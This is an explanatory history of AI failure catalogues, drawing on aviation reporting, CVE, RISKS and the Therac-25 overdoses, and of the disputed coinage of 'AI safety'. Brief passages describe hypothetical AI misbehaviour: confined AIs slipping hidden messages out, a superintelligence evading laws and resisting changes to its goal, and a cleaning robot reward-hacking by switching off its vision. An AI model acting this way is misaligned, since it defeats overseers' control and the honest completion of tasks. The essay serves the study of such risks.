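# A history of AI failure catalogues and of the term "AI safety"

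## How other fields recorded failures before AI did

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from AI systems, although people in the field dispute how much the term covers. Part of the work is collecting cases in which AI systems have gone wrong. These failure catalogues range from lists in papers to searchable public databases, and their makers hope that developers who can look up old mistakes will repeat fewer of them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published an early timeline of AI failures in 2016 and claims to have coined the term "AI safety".

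Before AI failures were catalogued, aviation authorities and computer security engineers already had long-running systems for recording problems, and computer scientists had kept a public collection of computer mishaps since 1985. People cataloguing AI failures later copied parts of these systems, so it helps to know how each one works and where it falls short.

### Failures, accidents, incidents and near misses

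*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) starts from definitions given in 1995 by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies software in dangerous machines. A failure is an event in which a system or component does not perform its expected function for a specified time under specified conditions. An error is a static condition, such as a mistake in a program, that may lead to a failure. An accident is an undesired and unplanned event that causes at least a specified level of loss. Only the definition of an accident includes loss, so a part can fail without hurting anyone, and a machine can hurt people even when every part does what its designers specified.

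Aviation law sets the level of loss that counts as an accident. In the US, the eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* defines an aircraft accident as an occurrence between boarding and disembarking in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or in which the aircraft is substantially damaged. An incident is any other occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". Damage confined to one failed engine does not count as substantial, so an engine failure of that kind is not by itself an accident.

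In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) uses a cockpit fire to illustrate the difference between an incident and an accident. The fire is an incident if the crew put it out quickly, but an accident if it burns them while they are putting it out. Under the regulations, burns count as serious injury only if they are second- or third-degree or affect more than 5 percent of the body, so a fire that only slightly reddened a crew member's finger would still be an incident.

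A near miss, or close call, is an incident in which nobody was harmed but someone easily could have been. The US aviation rules describe several examples but do not define the term. One example is a collision alarm that the pilot must obey to avoid a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. Near misses are valuable for studying safety because they are more common than crashes and the witnesses survive to describe them.

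### Accident files, confidential reports and numbered flaws

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps the most thorough kind of record, the investigated accident file. The law requires an aircraft's operator to notify the nearest NTSB office immediately after an accident or any of a list of serious incidents, which includes any in-flight fire, even if nobody is hurt. The operator must leave the wreckage where it is, except to free the injured, protect the wreckage or protect the public, and must keep the flight recordings and maintenance records. The operator must file a written report on an accident within ten days, with a statement from each crew member fit to give one, but has to file a report on an incident only if the Board asks.

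When the investigation ends, the Board indexes its report alongside the case record. Users can filter cases by location, weather, severity, aircraft, operator and phase of flight, or search the full text of the narrative. McGregor partly credits this self-examination for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. That is plausible, but equipment and training also improved over those decades, so the figure doesn't measure how much the records contributed on their own.

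Near misses leave no wreckage, and often the only people who know about one are those who made the mistake. US aviation learned the danger of keeping near misses quiet when TWA Flight 514 crashed in December 1974. According to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2016), investigators found that a United Airlines flight had run into a similar problem six weeks earlier. United had shared the warning only within the company.

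The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in May 1975, and in April 1976 it and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). General Aviation News (2019) explains that NASA receives the reports because it is an independent third party that can keep reporters anonymous. NASA also has no power to punish pilots. To encourage reporting, the FAA waives the fine or suspension for someone who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it within ten days. The waiver applies only if the case involves no crime, accident or lack of competence and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years.

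NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation with the authority to fix it.
2. They join reports of the same event into one record and choose which reports deserve full analysis.
3. They code those by a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories, and sometimes telephone the reporter to clear up a point.
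4. They remove everything that identifies the reporter and send back the strip bearing the name as proof of filing.
5. After a final check, the anonymous record enters a public database and the staff destroy the original.

This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA passes reports of either to the authorities with the names still on them.

By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Many alerts concern minor problems. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport committed to enlarging and moving a painted X so that pilots would not mistake an inactive stretch of pavement for an active one. NASA could not have ordered the repainting because ASRS has no direct authority to correct problems.

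The totals also need careful reading, because a count of voluntary reports depends on how much people fly and how willing they are to report, as well as on how often things go wrong. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and were back to 106,087 by 2023.

In computer security, the same flaw may sit in many products at once, and two engineers can describe it in different words without realising they mean the same thing. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which the MITRE Corporation maintains, solves this with standard names, as Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*. When someone publicly discloses a flaw, the system gives it an identifier that everyone can then cite. Other services attach severity scores to the identifier, researchers use it in their papers,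 and developers use it to make their software more secure.

The CVE list held 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote in 2020. Each entry records a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not it has hurt anyone, so the list is closer to a register of hazards than to a file of accidents. The AI Incident Database, which McGregor's paper introduced, drew on the NTSB's searchable cases and CVE's shared numbering.

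### Peter Neumann's RISKS forum

Computing's own collection of failures grew out of a dispute over missile defence. In the mid-1980s some council members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, wanted it to condemn President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative as too risky, but other members disliked the idea. As a compromise, the ACM's president, Adele Goldberg, asked Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, to chair a committee and start a public forum on the dangers of computers.

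The first issue of the RISKS Forum, a moderated mailing list, went out on 1 August 1985. The contents list of the RISKS Digest's *RISKS-1.46* (1986) includes both the missile debate and an item headed "Computer-Related Incidents Illustrating Risks to the Public". The catalogue came to depend heavily on one editor. Neumann moderated every issue himself for more than forty years and gathered thousands of cautionary cases, according to Senki's *In Tribute to Peter G. Neumann (1932–2026)*. He died on 16 May 2026, and in August the RISKS Digest (2026) reported that friends and fellow researchers were exploring ways forward.

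Neumann's book *Computer-Related Risks*, from the mid-1990s, sorts the sources of trouble into ten classes. Four arise while a system is being made: mistakes or omissions in its requirements, flaws in its design, faults in how the hardware is built, and software bugs. Four more arise once it is running: accidental mistakes by users, wilful misuse, equipment malfunction, and environmental problems such as natural disasters. The ninth class is faulty analysis of the concept, design or implementation. The tenth, which Neumann called evolution, covers maintenance, bad upgrades and decommissioning. Scott and Yampolskiy later found the list too broad in some respects and too narrow in others for classifying AI failures.

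RISKS had no investigators, and nobody had a duty to report to it. This matters for a scheme that sorts cases by cause, because somebody has to establish the cause before an editor can file the case. In one of the most widely cited computer-related disasters, that took almost a year, and several patients were harmed in the meantime.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

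The machine treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam with about 100 times the current, because the beam had to strike a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter then weakened considerably. A turntable moved the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the beam came on at X-ray strength with the turntable out of its X-ray position, the patient received a concentrated overdose of radiation.

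The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL did not duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied much more on software, which a single programmer had developed over several years, partly from older code. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It still put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at one in a hundred billion, with no explanation of where the number came from.

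Two software faults came to light, the first of which depended on fast typing. An operator who had entered "x" for X-ray by mistake could move the cursor up, change the entry to "e" for electron and return to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds. During that time the software was setting the machine's magnets, and it checked for changes only in the first part of the process. One routine therefore kept the beam settings for X-rays while another, running at the same time, moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The screen showed the corrected entry. Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

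The second fault was in a counter. While the operator prepared a treatment, the software ran a test routine several hundred times and added one to a variable on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold no value above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on at full energy with no target in place.

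The table gives Leveson and Turner's account of the six accidents. A typical single treatment is around 200 rads (the rad was the unit of absorbed radiation used at the time). The doses in the table are estimates, because simulations of the same fault gave widely different results on different machines.

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | Harm to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
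| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of a shoulder and arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was not possible |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Suspected a faulty switch and modified the machines |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and dead tissue; minor lasting disability | Ruled out both the machine and operator error |
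| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later | Said an overdose was not possible and suggested an electrical problem |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000 by the hospital's measurement, 25,000 by AECL's | Died of the overdose three weeks later | Reproduced the fault after the hospital explained how |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications related to the overdose | Found the counter fault |

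Before April 1986, each hospital worked almost alone. Other users heard nothing about the Marietta patient until after later accidents. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL wrote to four American users and told them to check the machine visually before each treatment, but did not mention that a patient had been injured.

Staff at Yakima saw a striped burn on a woman's hip. She slept on a heating pad, so they X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. In February 1986 AECL told them that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage", although it had known about the injury at Hamilton for seven months. The hospital attributed the woman's injury to "cause unknown".

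In March, Tyler's physicist, Fritz Hager, asked AECL about earlier overdoses. By his account, AECL said there had been none. An independent engineering firm then tested the machine for electrical faults and found nothing wrong. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the machine gave the second Tyler patient a fatal dose.

A shared record would have been most likely to save someone at this point. Three patients at three other hospitals had already suffered burns after treatment on the same model, and a physicist who could look that up would have had good reason to doubt the electric shock theory and keep the machine switched off. A record would have helped less in finding the fault itself. Hager and his operator found it by repeating exactly what she remembered typing until they could produce the error at will.

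Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, heard about the Tyler fault and looked for it in the older Therac-20. His machine had been blowing fuses ever since his centre acquired it, up to three times a week when a new class of students was learning to use it, and then not for months. Borger traced the blown fuses to the same bug. The students' unusual ways of editing triggered it, and the hardware protection cut in before the beam could turn on. Aviation would class these events as incidents, but for a long time the centre treated them as a minor fuse problem.

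The same coding mistake blew fuses on one machine and killed people on the other, which supports the central claim of Leveson's approach, system safety: "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". Leveson and Turner therefore refuse to blame the software alone. They also blame the removal of interlocks, unrealistic risk estimates, weak software engineering, and a management with no procedure for following up every reported incident. They write that coding errors are an unusual cause, and that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, where the program does what someone asked for but the request left something out. In Neumann's scheme, this case would belong under software bugs, design flaws and faulty analysis, and arguably under evolution as well, because the code was reused.

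### What a catalogue needs in order to prevent harm

A failure catalogue depends on people reporting failures. At the time of the overdoses, US rules required manufacturers and importers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries, but did not require hospitals, where the injuries happened, to do so. A government study that Leveson and Turner cite found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress extended the duty to health-care facilities in 1990. ASRS instead made it safe for people to report.

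Recording failures also requires investigating them, because a wrong explanation can do more damage than none. AECL could not reproduce the switch failure that it blamed for the Hamilton overdose, yet it told hospitals that its modification had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". Yakima's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out a malfunction partly because of that claim. Good investigation depends on evidence. At Marietta, someone had disabled the printout of treatment data, so no paper record of the dose survived.

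Common identifiers make it easier to find reports of the same flaw. Before the second Tyler accident, the Therac-25 injuries were recorded under a faulty switch, an unknown cause and a possible electric shock, so a search for any one of these would have missed the others. Even AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 shared routines with the Therac-20 until Borger's bug turned up. An identifier for the flaw, like those CVE now assigns, would have given users of both machines a single term to search for.

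A catalogue of failures helps only if somebody can act on what it contains, as the last Therac-25 accident shows. In November 1985, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL to install an independent interlock on the machine's turntable, but AECL did not. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, then spent months negotiating the repairs with the company while hospitals kept treating patients. In January 1987, the beam came on at Yakima with the turntable in the wrong position, which the interlock was meant to prevent. The American and Canadian authorities did not have AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine until February, ten months after Hager had shown the company how to reproduce an overdose.

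## Did Roman Yampolskiy coin "AI safety"?

Yampolskiy was not the first to write "AI safety". Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, used the phrase in a message to two mailing lists in May 2003, seven years before Yampolskiy says he coined it. Yampolskiy may still have been the first to use it in a peer-reviewed paper. In 2011 he proposed a new field, which he called "AI safety engineering" as an alternative to "machine ethics", then the more usual name for such work.

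### Machine ethics and Friendly AI

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave as moral agents or follow moral rules. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term in a 1987 article for *AI Magazine*. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines would embody values and assumptions whether or not their programmers intended it, so people ought to think about those values explicitly. He suggested "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. In Asimov's stories, these laws forbid robots to harm people, require them to obey orders, and let them protect themselves only when doing so breaks neither of the other two laws.

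In autumn 2005 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a symposium that defined machine ethics as a field. Three years later Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book on how to build artificial moral agents. Most of this work concerned machines with roughly human intelligence or less.

People who worried about far more capable machines used a different term, "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. That October, Yudkowsky told readers of the Extropians mailing list that he had been trading comments on "Friendly AI" with the researcher Ben Goertzel. Yudkowsky published the book-length *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001.

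*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes a Friendly AI as one whose actions, on the whole, benefit humanity. Yudkowsky thought the first AI that could improve itself could gain nearly absolute power over the world, so its goals mattered a great deal. In his design, its main goal was to become friendlier, and it would revise its idea of friendliness as it learned from experience. The Singularity Institute's early tax filings gave its purpose as to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), staff wrote that the theory of Friendly AI had to be "sufficiently complete" before the project itself could responsibly begin.

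The two groups had little contact, but their vocabularies overlapped. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) looked for "a machine ethics" that could cope with AI far beyond human ability. Luke Muehlhauser was then running the Singularity Institute, so even the institute closest to Yampolskiy's concerns had not yet settled on "AI safety" as the name for its subject.

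### Yampolskiy's case against machine ethics

Yampolskiy came to the subject from computer security, and his doctoral thesis was about detecting intruders from their behavior. His *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* began as a short paper for a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and Springer published it in the proceedings in 2013. In it, he listed ten names that researchers had given to this kind of work, including "roboethics", "cyborg ethics" and "ethicALife", and complained that most of the papers were purely philosophical.

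He had two main objections. First, people disagree about ethics, so researchers debating whether to give machines Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish principles could never satisfy everyone. Second, a machine that handled moral questions just as a person does would also do some of the immoral things people do. Yampolskiy wanted machines to be "inherently safe and law abiding" rather than to debate right and wrong, and he quoted the economist Robin Hanson at length in support. Hanson compared living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer and mostly want laws that protect property, whatever their neighbours value.

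The first objection is weaker than it looks, because laws also differ between countries and somebody has to decide what counts as safe. A country at least has a procedure for settling its laws, which moral philosophy lacks, but Yampolskiy did not make that argument.

Yampolskiy proposed "a new field we will term 'AI Safety Engineering'" in place of machine ethics. He described confinement in the most detail, which means keeping an AI in an environment where it cannot exchange unauthorised information with the outside world. He treated this as a computer security problem. A confined AI is useful only if people can ask it questions, so he suggested limiting them to "safe questions", which a human could answer without the machine's help.

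A scientist might have two seemingly equally promising cures for cancer, each of which will take about three years to test, and ask the machine which to try first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years, but she might have made the same choice by tossing a coin. The answer also fits into a single bit, the smallest unit of information, which leaves little room for a hidden message. A group of "AI safety engineers" would check each question beforehand. Under these restrictions, the machine can do little more than rank ideas that people have already had.

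Yampolskiy's "grand challenge" for the field was much harder. An AI as good at engineering as a person could design its own successor, which could design another, and so on. He wanted safety mechanisms that would still work after thousands of such generations. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. He acknowledged the view that nobody could meet this challenge, or prove that they had, because even one bug would break the guarantee, and a hardware fault could introduce one after the design was finished.

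The rest of the paper concerns policy. Yampolskiy called it unethical to research artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could solve problems in any domain. He proposed that review boards, like those for medical experiments, separate ordinary AI projects from ones that might lead to AGI. Funders would refuse the potential AGI projects, or governments would partly or wholly ban them, except for work on safety and control. He also rejected rights for robots, partly because software is easy to copy, so machines with votes would soon outnumber people.

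### Why he called it engineering

Part of Yampolskiy's aim was for practising computer scientists to take over the work from "theoreticians and philosophers", build limited systems to experiment on, and publish in specialist journals and conferences, which he urged his readers to start.

He explained the other part in a later interview with Muehlhauser. He said that a machine ethicist tries to build an artificial judge of right and wrong, while a safety engineer treats an AI as a product and asks whether it strictly follows its formal specification. His example was a military drone. A fully autonomous drone must make the ethical decision of which people are enemies worth killing, but one that finds possible targets and needs a person's order to fire leaves that decision to the person. He admitted that real cases were less clear-cut.

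Muehlhauser replied that the two approaches complemented each other. He thought engineering constraints might be enough for the limited systems of the time, but a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would have to want what people want. Yampolskiy agreed that safety engineering could work only on AIs that were not fully autonomous. He thought fully autonomous AIs "can never be safe and so should not be constructed", though he did not expect to persuade the world not to build them. He also thought that limits on what anyone can verify would rule out a proof that a self-improving machine would keep its values. Yet in his grand challenge of 2011, he had asked researchers for proofs of safety in machines of that kind.

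His engineering also differed from Leveson's. After the Therac-25 overdoses, she worked backwards from accidents to their causes. In 2011 Yampolskiy was mainly concerned with machines that did not exist yet and so had no accidents to study. He did not cite her work, and took his models from computer security and from earlier proposals for confining AI, including one that Eric Drexler published in 1986.

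### The version with Joshua Fox

Yampolskiy wrote a longer treatment, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, for the philosophy journal *Topoi*. The paper reuses much of the 2011 text, including the cancer example and the sentence that names the field. It adds Friendly AI to the list of existing names, but its conclusions are quite different.

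The change is clearest in how Yampolskiy treats Hanson's argument, which he had called elegant in 2011. Yampolskiy and Fox quote the same passage, then write that extending the argument to machines far more capable than people "is incorrect" when their minds are unlike ours. Law restrains people because they fear punishment and gain from cooperating. An AI much stronger than the state could evade the police and would need nothing that humans could offer in trade.

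They reject fixed rules for a similar reason. No list of rules covers every situation, and a machine smarter than the people who wrote the rules could find a way around them. They also don't expect intelligence to bring kindness with it, since a very capable system could in theory pursue any goal. It would also resist having that goal changed. They borrow an example from Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. A machine with a harmful goal would protect it in the same way.

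The remaining option is to give the machine the right goals at the start. Yampolskiy and Fox propose safety engineering "based on maximizing for what humans value", but warn that one value is not enough. A machine designed to maximize only happiness might wire people's brains to produce pleasure electrically. Engineers would therefore have to specify the whole range of human values and ensure that the system kept them as it improved itself. Yampolskiy and Fox call confinement, the main practical method of the 2011 paper, "a stopgap measure".

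This is very close to Friendly AI. Yampolskiy dismissed this programme in the interview with Muehlhauser, saying that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, so nobody could ever program them into a machine. "AI safety engineering" thus covered at least two projects almost from the beginning. One was to keep the machine a tool that makes no moral judgements, and the other was to give it human values and try to ensure that it keeps them.

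### The claim of 2016

Yampolskiy's claim to the name appears in the paper that contains his timeline of AI failures. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, write that in 2010 he "coined the phrase 'Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering' and its shorthand notation 'AI Safety'". They then qualify this:

- "It is possible that someone used the phrase informally before."
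- "To the best of our knowledge", Yampolskiy was the first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication and to make it popular.
- M. Rodd had used the term "Safe AI" in 1995, in a journal article with the title "Safe AI—is this possible?"

"Our knowledge" probably means Yampolskiy's own, although the third person makes this sound like testimony from a colleague. The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, looks like a joke about the company's spelling checker, and Yampolskiy is the only author of the journal version, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018).

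The evidence differs for each of the passage's three claims: that Yampolskiy thought of the term "AI safety" first, that he was the first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication, and that he brought it into general use.

### Who wrote the words first

Rodd's title already comes close to "AI safety". "Safe AI" describes a kind of system, while "AI safety" names a subject of study, but the step from one to the other is small. Hibbard went from the first phrase to the second within two days in 2003, while arguing with Yudkowsky.

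On 9 May, Hibbard's (2003) *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* accused the Singularity Institute of overlooking the role of politics "in creating safe AI". He expected companies and governments to own the most powerful systems and to give them their owners' values, such as profit or military power. He argued that only a public movement and government regulation could make such systems serve everyone. He compared this regulation to the rules that stop companies selling dangerous cars and household chemicals.

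Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard had a different model of AI, in which officials could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard (2003) replied on 11 May, on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists, under the subject line "Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis". His message uses the phrase "AI safety" three times. He began by conceding that he had "never claimed that AI safety is a sure thing". He then argued that "the proper domain for ensuring AI safety is the AI's values", rather than its thought processes, and that the institute was working in "the wrong domain for addressing AI safety" by trying to control how an AI derived its values.

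Durant Schoon sided with the institute. On 14 May, Schoon (2003) quoted the last two of those sentences and replied that an AI would be safer if it understood why its values were good, because it could then reconstruct them if they were corrupted. He himself wrote of preserving "Friendliness", so his message shows that people read Hibbard's phrase, but not that anyone else adopted it.

Hibbard neither defined "AI safety" nor presented it as new. He seems to have simply put two ordinary words together. A few months earlier, he had used a different expression, "the key to human safety", in a passage that Yudkowsky (2002) quoted on SL4. His message of 11 May shows that the phrase "AI safety" was in use by then, but other people may have used it before him.

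If "coined" has its usual meaning, Hibbard's message disproves the claim that Yampolskiy coined the term in 2010. It does not contradict Yampolskiy's caveat, which allowed for use in informal settings, because a mailing list is such a setting. He could also have come up with the phrase without seeing Hibbard's message. The 2010 date depends on his word, because the earliest publication he cites for his ideas on AI safety is the 2011 conference paper.

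Yampolskiy used "AI safety" on its own five times in that paper, in addition to "AI safety engineering" and "AI safety engineers". But he presented only the long name as new and never introduced the short one as its abbreviation. Just after naming the field, he wrote of "a common theme in AI safety research" and traced that theme back to Drexler. In his conclusion, he wrote that "the topic of AI safety" had slowly begun to appear in mainstream publications, and suggested that advocacy by groups such as the Singularity Institute might be one reason.

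In these passages, Yampolskiy may have been shortening his own new term and applying it to older work that he thought belonged under it. It is at least as plausible that he was referring to a subject his audience already knew about. Either way, he did not claim in 2011 to have invented the shorter phrase.

### The first peer-reviewed use

This is the narrowest of Yampolskiy's claims and the most plausible. Hibbard's messages do not affect it, and neither does Rodd's article if only the exact words count. But a claim to be first is very hard to prove, because a single older paper with the phrase anywhere in its text would refute it. Yampolskiy does not describe how he searched for one.

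Yampolskiy wrote in 2011 that "some concrete work in this important area has already begun", and cited three publications by Diana Gordon-Spears. She presented the first, "Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers", at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 1998. Yampolskiy and Fox also cite critics of Asimov's laws going back to the 1980s, including Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni in 1994. Any of these writers, or others working on dependable software, might have written "AI safety" in passing. Checking this would require searching the full text of such papers, since a search of titles would miss even the short form in Yampolskiy's own paper.

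The claim also depends on which date counts. Yampolskiy gave the talk in 2011, but the printed proceedings are dated 2013, so a peer-reviewed 2012 paper containing the phrase would come after his talk but before its publication.

Even if Yampolskiy coined the term, he was not the first to work on the subject. By his own account, other researchers had already published on making AI systems safe, and Gordon-Spears had done so at a leading machine learning conference thirteen years before Yampolskiy's talk.

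### Whether he made the term popular

By 2016 "AI safety" was in wide use. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite eleven web pages as evidence, from OpenAI, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute and others. These show that people had adopted the name, but not where they got it. The best link to Yampolskiy is the phrase "ai-safety-engineering" in the web address of an August 2014 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. That is his longer and more distinctive phrase, and the institute had certainly read him, because Muehlhauser had interviewed him about it.

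Others explain the term's wider spread differently. David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, recalls in *Alignment and safety part one* that people worried about human extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they did so to make their concern more respectable by grouping it with problems such as car crashes. This is one participant's memory, but it would explain why the short name spread several years after Yampolskiy's talk. Burden et al. attribute the field's growth in those years largely to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to rapid progress in machine learning, which drew in researchers and money. That growth would have spread the field's name regardless of who first suggested it.

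Yampolskiy did promote the term, and he can fairly be called one of the people who spread it. He lists publications on the subject for every year from 2011 to 2016, and he told Muehlhauser that he was writing a popular book because most people do not read research papers. Showing that he did the most to spread the term would require tracing other writers' use of "AI safety" to his papers, through citations or their own recollections. Neither he nor his university has offered such evidence.

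### How the caveats disappeared

By 2025 his employer was making the claim without qualification. In the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), an article from its communications office, Betty Coffman writes that Yampolskiy "literally coined the term 'AI safety'". She gives no date, publication or source. She also leaves out the possible informal use, Rodd, the restriction to peer-reviewed work and the word "engineering", which had qualified earlier versions of the claim.

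His biography in a widely read online encyclopedia uses slightly more careful wording, describing him as "considered to have coined" the term in a 2011 publication. That is the year of his conference paper, not the year he gives for the coinage. The sentence cites a question-and-answer piece that the University of Louisville published in July 2024 and a 2025 Business Insider story about his prediction that AI could put 99 percent of workers out of a job by 2030.

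References like these can show that people credit Yampolskiy with the term, but they are poor evidence of what anyone wrote before 2010. The encyclopedia's first reference leads to the university where he works, and the news story is about unemployment.

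## How the name spread and what it came to cover

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013), a name that did not include "AI safety". Singularity University had acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations.

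MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) described the vagueness of the institute's new name as an advantage, because researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow. After months of planning, Muehlhauser set out a strategy for the year of less public outreach and more "Friendly AI math research". Yampolskiy had given his talk more than a year earlier, but the people most likely to adopt his term were still using Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI".

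### The Puerto Rico conference and its grants

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, adopted the name during 2015. That January it brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organising committee included three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, co-authors of the standard AI textbook. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", on whether "friendly AI" was possible. Yudkowsky and Hibbard, who had argued about that question on mailing lists in 2003, both appear in the group photograph.

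The conference was titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Soon afterwards Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research "aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity", according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) announced the same money as funding for "safe and beneficial development" of AI. By August, the institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) was calling the grant winners "37 AI safety research teams", who were to share $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. In October the institute put its page about the January meeting under the heading "AI safety conference".

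The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) still used the older wording, with a chapter on the growth of a "Beneficial AI Movement". But the institute's grants associated the name "AI safety" with funding and with respected researchers in the field. One recipient, Thomas Dietterich, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

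Many AI researchers still disliked talk of highly advanced machines. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had compared worrying about them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute noticed that speakers at the White House's 2016 symposia on AI often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

That August, Dario Amodei explained why he had just written a paper on the subject, in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. Amodei was a machine learning researcher who had recently moved from Google to OpenAI. He had found many papers on how learning systems go wrong, but they were scattered and often old. He also found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but they wrote about machines smarter than people, and he wanted to stick to systems that people were building or would build within a few years.

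*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design of an AI system. Aviation law defines accidents by the size of the loss, but this definition also depends on the cause, so it excludes intended harm. The paper lists privacy, fairness, security against attackers and deliberate abuse as related problems. Amodei and colleagues write that people often call accident risk "AI safety" in public discussions, so the name was already in use.

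Yampolskiy's definition of "AI safety" centred on attacks, which were outside the scope of Amodei's paper. In a 2016 definition that Scott and Yampolskiy quote, he said the goal was to make sure that "zero attacks succeed in bypassing the safety mechanisms".

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. A learning system has an objective function, a formula that scores how well it is doing. The designer may choose the wrong formula, the right one may take too many resources to check often, or the system may learn badly from a correct one. The researchers divide these failures into five problems and illustrate them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

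| Problem | What went wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Wrong objective | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Objective too expensive to check often | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it cannot keep asking whose things they are |
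| Safe exploration | Faulty learning | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | Faulty learning | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

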